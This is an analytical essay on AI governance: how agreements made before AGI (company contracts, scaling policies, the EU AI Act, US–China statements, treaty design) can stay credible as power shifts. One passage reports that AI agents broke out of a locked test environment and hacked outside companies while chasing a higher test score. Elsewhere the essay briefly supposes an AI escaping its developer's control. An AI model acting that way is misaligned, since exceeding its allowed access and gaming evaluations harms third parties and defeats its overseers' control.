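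In April 2026 the two companies removed that condition too. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technology's progress. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer has exclusive rights.

Over seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft based their agreement first on the board's judgement, then on a profit figure, then on a panel, and finally on fixed dates. They learned that "AGI" was too vague for a contract with so much money at stake. Their interests had also changed, since OpenAI wanted freedom to work with other cloud companies and Microsoft wanted to keep its access. A court could have enforced the original clause, but it would first have had to decide what AGI was.

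Any post-AGI agreement faces the same difficulty of specifying when its main terms take effect. The seabed negotiators tied their review to an event that never happened. The US and China could disagree about whether an event had already happened, and the country that stood to pay would have a strong incentive to deny it. A treaty that takes effect on a set date, or when one country's share of computing power passes a set level, would leave less to argue about but would be more likely to take effect at the wrong time.

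### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would sort its models into levels by how much harm they could do, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It had not yet worked out what the higher levels would require.

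The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it was sure that the model needed them. But a version of the policy from October 2024 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival's model reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has promised to publish regular risk reports. It would still consider delaying its work if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

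Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model was dangerous enough to cross a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could achieve the highest level of security without outside help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

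The trouble with the tests became clear only after the promise was made, which counts against fixing exact thresholds years in advance. The pressure from competition was foreseeable. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and anyone could have predicted that pausing alone would put it at a greater disadvantage as the market grew. Waiting until 2026 to make the promise would not have solved that problem, but a rule that also bound its competitors might have.

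Anthropic could also withdraw the promise without the consent of anyone who relied on it. Its board could change the policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up to protect its mission.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by purpose, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing. A model that people could use for almost anything fit this scheme poorly. Governments were already discussing this gap when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament and member states then made it central to their negotiations. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes rather than binding rules for such models. France and Germany had promising AI companies of their own. The negotiators settled on binding rules that December, and the law took effect in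 August 2024.

If the EU had passed the first draft of its AI Act in 2021, the law would have contained almost nothing about the most important AI systems of the next few years. This is the clearest case in favour of waiting, although the EU waited only about three years and worked on the text throughout.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) it learns from. By that rule, a model with 500 billion parameters would cross the threshold after learning from about 3.3 trillion tokens. Developers above the threshold have to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They can argue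 that a particular model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

Any fixed computation threshold goes out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years with about a ninth as many. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold as technology improves. Parliament or the member states can block a change, normally within three months. Changing the duties themselves takes a new law.

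This division is better than the one in the 1977 satellite plan, which fixed the shares and the engineering together. However, the Commission could also use its power to correct the threshold to weaken the rule, by raising the threshold to please developers.

The EU has already changed part of the Act by ordinary legislation. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and also wanted to reduce the burden on business.

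The standards were in fact missing, but companies also had an interest in avoiding the burden of compliance, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the delay. A lack of enforcement doesn't explain it, because the Act provides for heavy fines. Fines can make companies obey a law, but they don't stop legislators from changing it. An agreement meant to protect a weaker party therefore needs to be hard to amend, as well as penalize breaches.

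### What the US and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments, which are at the centre of Moorhouse's argument, have also begun to make promises about AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the White House, both sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one calls it AI.

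Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

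Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed there differ:

- Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a more specific agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made with AI, and then that no "major military operation" should start without one.
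- In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control. It does not mention military decisions.

The difference between "any" decision and a "major" operation matters because an AI system that picks a single target might break the first rule but comply with the second. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* that by 28 November 2026 neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

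These are political statements rather than a treaty, so either government could change its mind without breaking international law. The governments have announced no inspections or penalties, and nothing they have announced divides future power or resources. A call about a runaway AI system would help both countries whoever was ahead, so neither had to give up any advantage by agreeing to take such calls.

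The US and China have kept competing over what would decide who wins. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thought American laboratories had to keep their lead and saw no conflict between this and the military understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. It is too early to know whether either country will keep its promises when doing so goes against its interests.

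### Who had to consent to the changes

People who had been promised something did best when the promise couldn't be changed without their agreement. Microsoft gave up the chance of a larger share of OpenAI's business, but got 27% of the company and a licence that would continue after AGI. The attorneys general could have fought OpenAI's restructuring in court, and the nonprofit ended up with control and a large block of shares. Anthropic could change what it had promised without the consent of anyone outside its own institutions. Job applicants in Europe couldn't veto the delay of rules meant to protect them from biased hiring systems, and they got nothing in return.

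This supports letting parties revise an agreement only by joint consent. It also shows that the outcome depends heavily on who counts as a party. OpenAI's cap was meant to benefit humanity, but humanity was not a party to the negotiations over replacing it, which involved Microsoft, SoftBank and two state officials.

Whether a promise was tightened or relaxed roughly indicates why it changed. People who change their promises because they have learned something should sometimes find that they promised too little, and the EU did add duties when general-purpose models became important. Most of the companies' changes relaxed promises that had become burdensome. So the first draft of the AI Act and the contractual definition of AGI support waiting, or at least writing terms that are easy to correct. The profit cap supports making commitments more binding, because OpenAI dropped it when the extreme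 success it was meant for had become more likely.

Stricter promises would also have had drawbacks. If OpenAI had been unable to remove its cap, investors might have moved their money to a company without one, and the public would have had neither the cap nor the shares. If Anthropic had been unable to cancel a pause, a developer with weaker safeguards might have taken the lead. In both cases, a firmer promise by one company would have helped much less than the same promise by all its rivals, which is why recent proposals to pace AI development would have governments bind all developers at once.

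## Agreeing on procedures and limits instead of outcomes

The US and China could settle a few terms now and agree on who will decide the rest, by what method and within what limits, much as South Africa's negotiators did with their interim constitution. This would be an alternative to both a permanent half-and-half treaty and no treaty.

O'Keefe worked out a legal version of this idea in 2019. He argues that an agreement made before AGI may serve its drafters' purpose only if the parties also promise to accept some decisions made after AGI, with better knowledge. He calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission". The constraints matter because courts won't enforce a promise so open-ended that nobody can tell what the parties owe each other.

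### Five tools from contract law

The simplest tool is an option. In a textbook case that O'Keefe cites, a landowner offers to sell a plot for $5,000 and, in return for $100, promises to keep the offer open for thirty days. A small country could pay an AI company now for the right to buy 1% of the company's computing capacity, at today's price, at any time in the first ten years after AGI. The country would learn what the capacity was good for before paying the full price. But the holder of an option can only accept or refuse the original terms. If computing became almost free after AGI and something else became scarce, this option would be worthless.

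Courts also occasionally release people from contracts when circumstances change drastically. A builder needn't finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down. But a shipowner who has agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran must still deliver it if war closes the Suez Canal and lengthens the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000. If a city leased an office block for thirty years to house a call centre and AI then took over the calls, the city would probably still owe the rent, since it could use the offices for something else.

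Treaty law has a similar doctrine, but the Vienna Convention restricts it tightly. A state may withdraw because of a fundamental change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The state can't use the doctrine to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. According to a legal scholar whom O'Keefe quotes, no state had ever won a court case with it. A state that had signed a post-AGI agreement would have an especially weak claim, because it could hardly deny having foreseen AGI. A division of star systems might also count as a boundary. These limits would reassure the weaker country, but they also make the law an unreliable way to undo a mistake.

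The parties can write their own rule for unforeseen losses. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield, whom O'Keefe draws on, argued that such a loss should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent or insure against it. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and wrecked equipment that the US and China owned jointly, a tribunal applying this rule would probably make the country that trained the system pay.

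Drafters who can't foresee the right rule can write a broad standard instead, such as "best efforts". In one American publishing case, a court enforced a duty to market books with professional skill, because it could compare the defendant with other publishers. In another, an author and a publisher had promised to use their best efforts to agree on a new contract, and the court refused to enforce the promise because it had nothing to measure their efforts against. AI companies might promise to use their best efforts to keep their models from helping anyone build biological weapons. A court could enforce that promise once the industry had established practices. But if only two developers remained at the frontier after AGI, the court would judge each by a standard the two had largely set themselves.

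Governments can be serious about a treaty even when its language is vague. Koremenos argues that states choose vague language deliberately and expect the resulting agreements to influence what other states do.

The parties can also promise to renegotiate if certain events occur. A 1994 model contract for oil exploration in Qatar obliges both sides to negotiate in good faith if new laws or customs duties damage the contractor's finances, and to seek a solution that preserves the contract's "economic equilibrium". Two AI companies that had divided a data centre between them could adopt a similar clause in case a new kind of chip made one half obsolete. However, some tribunals have held that a promise to negotiate does not oblige the parties to agree. Each side's bargaining power then depends on what will happen if the talks fail.

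Finally, the parties can ask someone outside the agreement to rule on disputes. Experts often settle technical questions and arbitrators settle legal ones. Large construction projects outside the US often appoint a board of three experts at the start, so that people who know the project are available when a dispute arises. A board like this could decide whether an AI system met the definition that brings a treaty's main terms into effect. OpenAI and Microsoft gave a similar question to a panel before removing it from their contract.

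Lawyers advise against naming a particular expert years in advance, because the expert may have died, retired or acquired a conflict of interest by the time anyone needs a ruling. Naming a particular AI model as arbiter carries similar risks, because the developer might withdraw it or one party might learn how to manipulate it. It would be safer to name the body that will choose a model when the time comes. Even a fair arbiter would be little help if a country's duties depended on facts the arbiter couldn't verify, such as how fast the country's secret algorithms were improving.

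### Who gains from flexible terms

When O'Keefe announced his report on a forum, a reader replied that making contracts easier to adjust might leave the world worse off. The reader argued that one group is likely to become far more powerful than the others soon after AGI, and everyone else will want to be confident that it will keep its earlier promises. If those promises are flexible, the powerful group will be able to win most arguments about what they require.

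O'Keefe answered that his tools settle what a contract requires without changing it. That is a fair point about law, but it won't reassure a weaker party whose rival controls the process. More importantly, he said that drafters have to compare the expected harm of rigid terms with that of terms a powerful party can exploit. Sometimes the expected harm from exploitation is so large that flexibility isn't worth having. Flexibility may be worth the risk when a rigid term depends on an assumption that probably won't survive AGI, and when the procedure for settling the details is strong enough.

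Within the same treaty, a rigid version of one term can be better while a flexible version of another is. Take the definition of an AI chip, with purely illustrative figures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rigid definition written today will fail within ten years, in which case the treaty would lose 20% of its value. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the stronger country would twist a flexible definition, in which case the treaty would lose 30%. The expected loss is 18% with the rigid definition and 9% with the flexible one.

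Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a fixed share for the loser of the race will prove badly wrong, again with a loss of 20%, but a 50% chance that the stronger country will take everything if the share can be revised. The expected loss is then 2% if the share is fixed and 50% if it isn't. So the drafters should generally fix the terms that protect the weaker side and leave the terms that describe the technology open to revision.

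O'Keefe also suggests deciding in advance what happens if renegotiation fails, and penalizing the party that would otherwise have the advantage if it does. This works only if someone can collect the penalty. A shift in power also doesn't always make terms worse. For example, after independence, the governments of many former colonies demanded changes to concessions that foreign companies had obtained under colonial rule on terms that heavily favored the companies.

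### Expiry dates and treaties in stages

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. But under a twenty-year treaty like the one in Moorhouse's Forethought paper, both sides may race before the deadline, and the stronger one may then dictate the new terms. How much harm those dictated terms could do depends greatly on what exactly expires.

Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 units in Moorhouse's model become usable during the treaty's term, and the two countries take 500 each. When the term ends, one country is dominant and takes the other 9,000. Assuming even odds and logarithmic utility, the treaty is worth about 2,180 units to each country at signing if the loser keeps its 500. Racing is worth only 100, while a permanent treaty over everything would be worth 5,000. Even a treaty over a hundredth of the resources would be worth about 700. But if the winner can also seize the loser's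 500 units when the treaty lapses, signing it is worth little more than racing.

The duty to share new resources can expire without destroying most of the insurance, as long as the loser's ownership of what it already holds and the ban on attacking it do not expire.

The race before the deadline is harder to prevent. Suppose either country can spend 100 of its 500 units preparing for the end of the term, and that if only one does, its chance of becoming dominant rises from 50% to 70%. The treaty is then worth about 3,650 to the country that prepares and 1,210 to the one that doesn't. Each country gains by preparing, whatever the other does. When both prepare, the odds are even again and the treaty is worth about 1,940 to each, less than if neither had prepared.

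Guaranteeing the loser a minimum share of the later resources would reduce the loser's losses, but it stops this race only if the minimum is at least about 47%. With a lower guarantee, each country still has a reason to spend its 100 units. The required minimum would be lower if preparing took more units.

The countries could also negotiate the next stage early. Moorhouse would wait until near the end of the current stage, when both sides know more, but in his model most of the value of a bargain disappears only when one side is far ahead. It might be safer to open talks as soon as the odds begin to move, while the current stage still has years left. Both governments would need an agreed way to estimate those odds, and each would have reasons to hide its real position.

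### Principles for wiser people to apply

Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests going further than Moorhouse's clauses for voiding bad deals. The parties would agree on principles of exchange and leave wiser actors to work out the whole deal from them. But judging a deal may be easier than writing one. A court can often see that a contract is grossly unfair without knowing which of many fair contracts the parties would have signed.

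The larger difficulty is who interprets the agreement. A 10% chance that the interpreter will give the winner everything reduces the value of equal shares from 5,000 units to about 3,380, the same reduction as from a 10% chance that the winner will break its word.

Detailed terms that nobody could reinterpret would be better than that, unless they wasted about a third of what they divided. Terms about technology that nobody has seen might well waste that much, so Cotton-Barratt's proposal deserves serious consideration. But the parties would still have to agree now on detailed terms for choosing and replacing the wiser actors. If the winner could fill the vacancies, the loser would have no insurance left.

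### One superintelligence for both powers

OscarD, a commenter on the same post, thinks dividing the universe into two camps would be a mistake, because the camps might threaten or fight each other, or waste resources competing for them. OscarD suggests that the US and China build one superintelligence together, with each country given some influence inside it through a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral views bargain over what to do. A single agent weighing several moral views should be able to trade between them more easily than two governments that distrust each other.

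In a more ambitious version, the two governments would agree on a few moral precepts, or only on a process of moral reflection. They would train the system on Western and Chinese texts and then let it decide how to act. OscarD thinks both governments would sign because each sincerely believes that good reflection would show its own values to be right. The project would also remove the reason to race, and it might solve the enforcement problem, since the two countries might need a jointly built AI to enforce a division anyway. OscarD concedes that the idea is far from anything politicians would discuss today. Another commenter, Will Aldred, added that a united humanity would be in a stronger position if it ever met an alien civilisation.

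The appeal of the ambitious version depends on how averse the governments are to the risk of losing the argument. Suppose each is 80% sure that reflection will favour its values, and that the favoured side gets all the influence. A government that is indifferent to risk would value this at about 8,000 units, more than an even split. A government with logarithmic utility would value it at only about 1,585. If the parliament reserved a fifth of the influence for each side and gave the rest to the side that reflection favoured, the cautious government would value the arrangement at about 6,060, also more than an even split.

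But the two governments can't both be 80% likely to be right. An observer who thought the odds were even would value that last arrangement at 4,000 units to each government, less than a plain split. With preferences like these, the extra surplus comes from overconfidence on at least one side. A government that cared more about being right than about winning wouldn't count an unwelcome verdict as a loss, though its officials might start to care a lot about which texts were used in training.

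Building one system also concentrates all the risk in it. If the developers trained it badly, no other power could notice the mistake or offer people somewhere else to live.

### Agreeing not to build it yet

Michael Dickens has proposed a ban on building superintelligence until it is known to be safe, and that ban would come before any of this. In a comment under the same post, he welcomed the idea of a global agreement on what the system should do, but only once developers know how to build it safely.

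Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for something similar in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home won't be enough. Lifland argues that the US should pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

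Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A ban that held would also help with Moorhouse's problem, because neither country could win while nobody was building. The odds would stay closer to even, so the two governments could take longer to agree on a division without losing the chance to make one. But a ban doesn't settle who will win once it ends, so both countries would have reasons to prepare in secret for that day, just as they would before a treaty expired. Moorhouse's promised share gives each country less reason to cheat on Dickens's ban, and both governments could use the time the ban provides to write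 better terms for the share.

### Agreements that keep a question open

Some proposals would only prevent anyone from settling a question too soon. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary limit on missions to other star systems. Several recent proposals would similarly limit the pace of AI development.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers warned that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In O'Keefe's terms, they want an option, but no other party has yet promised to honour it.

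A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately.

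Amodei first called for a slower pace that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His November essay turned that call into principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

Critics think this would gain too little time. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near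 the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver ought to stop.

A few extra months might allow one round of technical talks between Washington and Beijing, but would not be enough to negotiate any ambitious treaty, given that START took nine years. A short delay is more useful if governments have already drafted what they want to sign.

Limits on pace also affect who wins, because whoever is ahead at the start tends to stay ahead if every developer slows down equally. Amodei wants the US to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The Chinese government could easily read that as an offer to make the American lead permanent. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". A promise of shares might make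 pacing easier to accept, because the country that is behind would receive something even if it never caught up.

### A two-power treaty, clause by clause

The treaty below combines several of these ideas. It is an illustration, and all the figures in it are open to argument.

| Subject | Term | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | Each country gets at least 30% by value of all newly usable resources, of whatever kind. The rest of the world gets at least 20%. | Fixed. A country's minimum can fall only with its own consent, and the rest of the world's can only rise. |
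| Conquest | Neither country may attack the other, seize its territory or disable its AI systems. | Fixed, with no expiry date. |
| The remaining 20% | The two countries divide it by negotiation. | Reviewed every five years, for resources that became usable in that time. If talks fail, this part goes to the rest of the world. |
| Technical rules | These cover definitions, inspections and limits on computing power. | Reviewed every year, or within 30 days if either country asks. If talks fail, the arbiter chooses one side's final proposal. |
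| Other star systems | Nobody launches settlement missions for ten years. | The countries can extend the limit together. If they don't, each may settle only in proportion to its share. |
| Disputes | Each country names one arbiter, and those two choose a third. | The arbiters interpret the terms and can halt a dangerous activity for 90 days. They can't reduce a minimum share. |
| Amendments | Both countries must approve a change twice, a year apart. | Fixed. |

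The fixed terms protect whoever loses the race, and the terms under review mostly describe technology, as O'Keefe's comparison suggests they should. Leaving a fifth of the resources open lowers the treaty's value to each country only slightly. Each would end up with 4,000 of Moorhouse's 10,000 units if the two were certain to share that fifth equally, and the treaty would still be worth about 3,870 to each at signing if the stronger one were certain to take all of it.

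When the arbiter must choose between two final proposals on a technical rule, an extreme one is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to be moderate. If talks fail, the remaining 20% goes to the rest of the world, so neither country gains by stalling.

#### A surprise discovery

Suppose in the sixth year American physicists find a source of energy nobody had imagined. The treaty covers it, because the minimum shares apply to resources of any kind. But somebody has to value the discovery, and the US will want a low valuation. The arbiters may have to rely on American data, so the inspection rules would need to give them access to it.

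A cheap weapon that could destroy both countries would be a harder case. The arbiters could halt work on it for 90 days, and either government could call a review of the technical rules within 30 days. Creating a permanent joint authority over the weapon would require an amendment, and the two approvals, a year apart, could take far too long. The drafters might allow a faster procedure for emergencies, but a leader could invent an emergency to rush something else through. Requiring both countries' consent would still protect the weaker one, unless its own officials panicked and agreed.

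#### A sudden lead

Suppose next that the US pulls ahead and has an 85% chance of winning an open contest. In Moorhouse's model, it values that contest at about 2,500 units. That is less than the 3,000 the treaty guarantees it, so it has no reason to break the treaty.

If the US's chance of winning then jumps to 99% within a month, it values the contest at 9,120 but can get at most 5,000 under the treaty. Breaking the treaty becomes attractive once that chance reaches about 92% if the US expects to get all of the remaining fifth, 90% if it expects half, and 87% if it expects none. So sending that fifth to outsiders when talks fail makes a breach slightly more tempting. With the farmers' milder dislike of risk, these thresholds fall to about 70%, 63% and 54%, and the treaty would depend on enforcement almost from the start.

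No wording in an agreement can restrain a country that is 99% sure of winning. The technical rules would have to prevent either country from becoming that sure, or at least reveal it while the other could still respond. This is the best reason to let either side call for a review within 30 days.

#### A change of values

Twenty years later, people in both countries might conclude that digital minds should own resources themselves, or that other star systems should stay empty. Each country could give away part of its own share immediately, because the treaty assigns ownership of the resources and leaves their use to the owners. The two governments could also agree to amend the treaty. The year between approvals would give both publics time to reconsider, though it would be weak protection if a persuasive AI system had changed their minds.

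If only one country's values change, it has fewer options. Suppose the Chinese government comes to believe that American companies are mistreating billions of digital minds. The treaty forbids China from intervening by force. China could offer the US some of its resources in return for better treatment, but the US might refuse, and the digital minds are not represented in the negotiations.

The drafters could add a fixed ban on cruelty and let the arbiters interpret it. This would write a moral judgement into the treaty before anyone knew which digital minds could suffer, and it would give a powerful country an excuse to accuse its rival. Without the ban, the minimum share that protects the weaker country would also protect whatever the share's owner chose to do with it, including cruelty.
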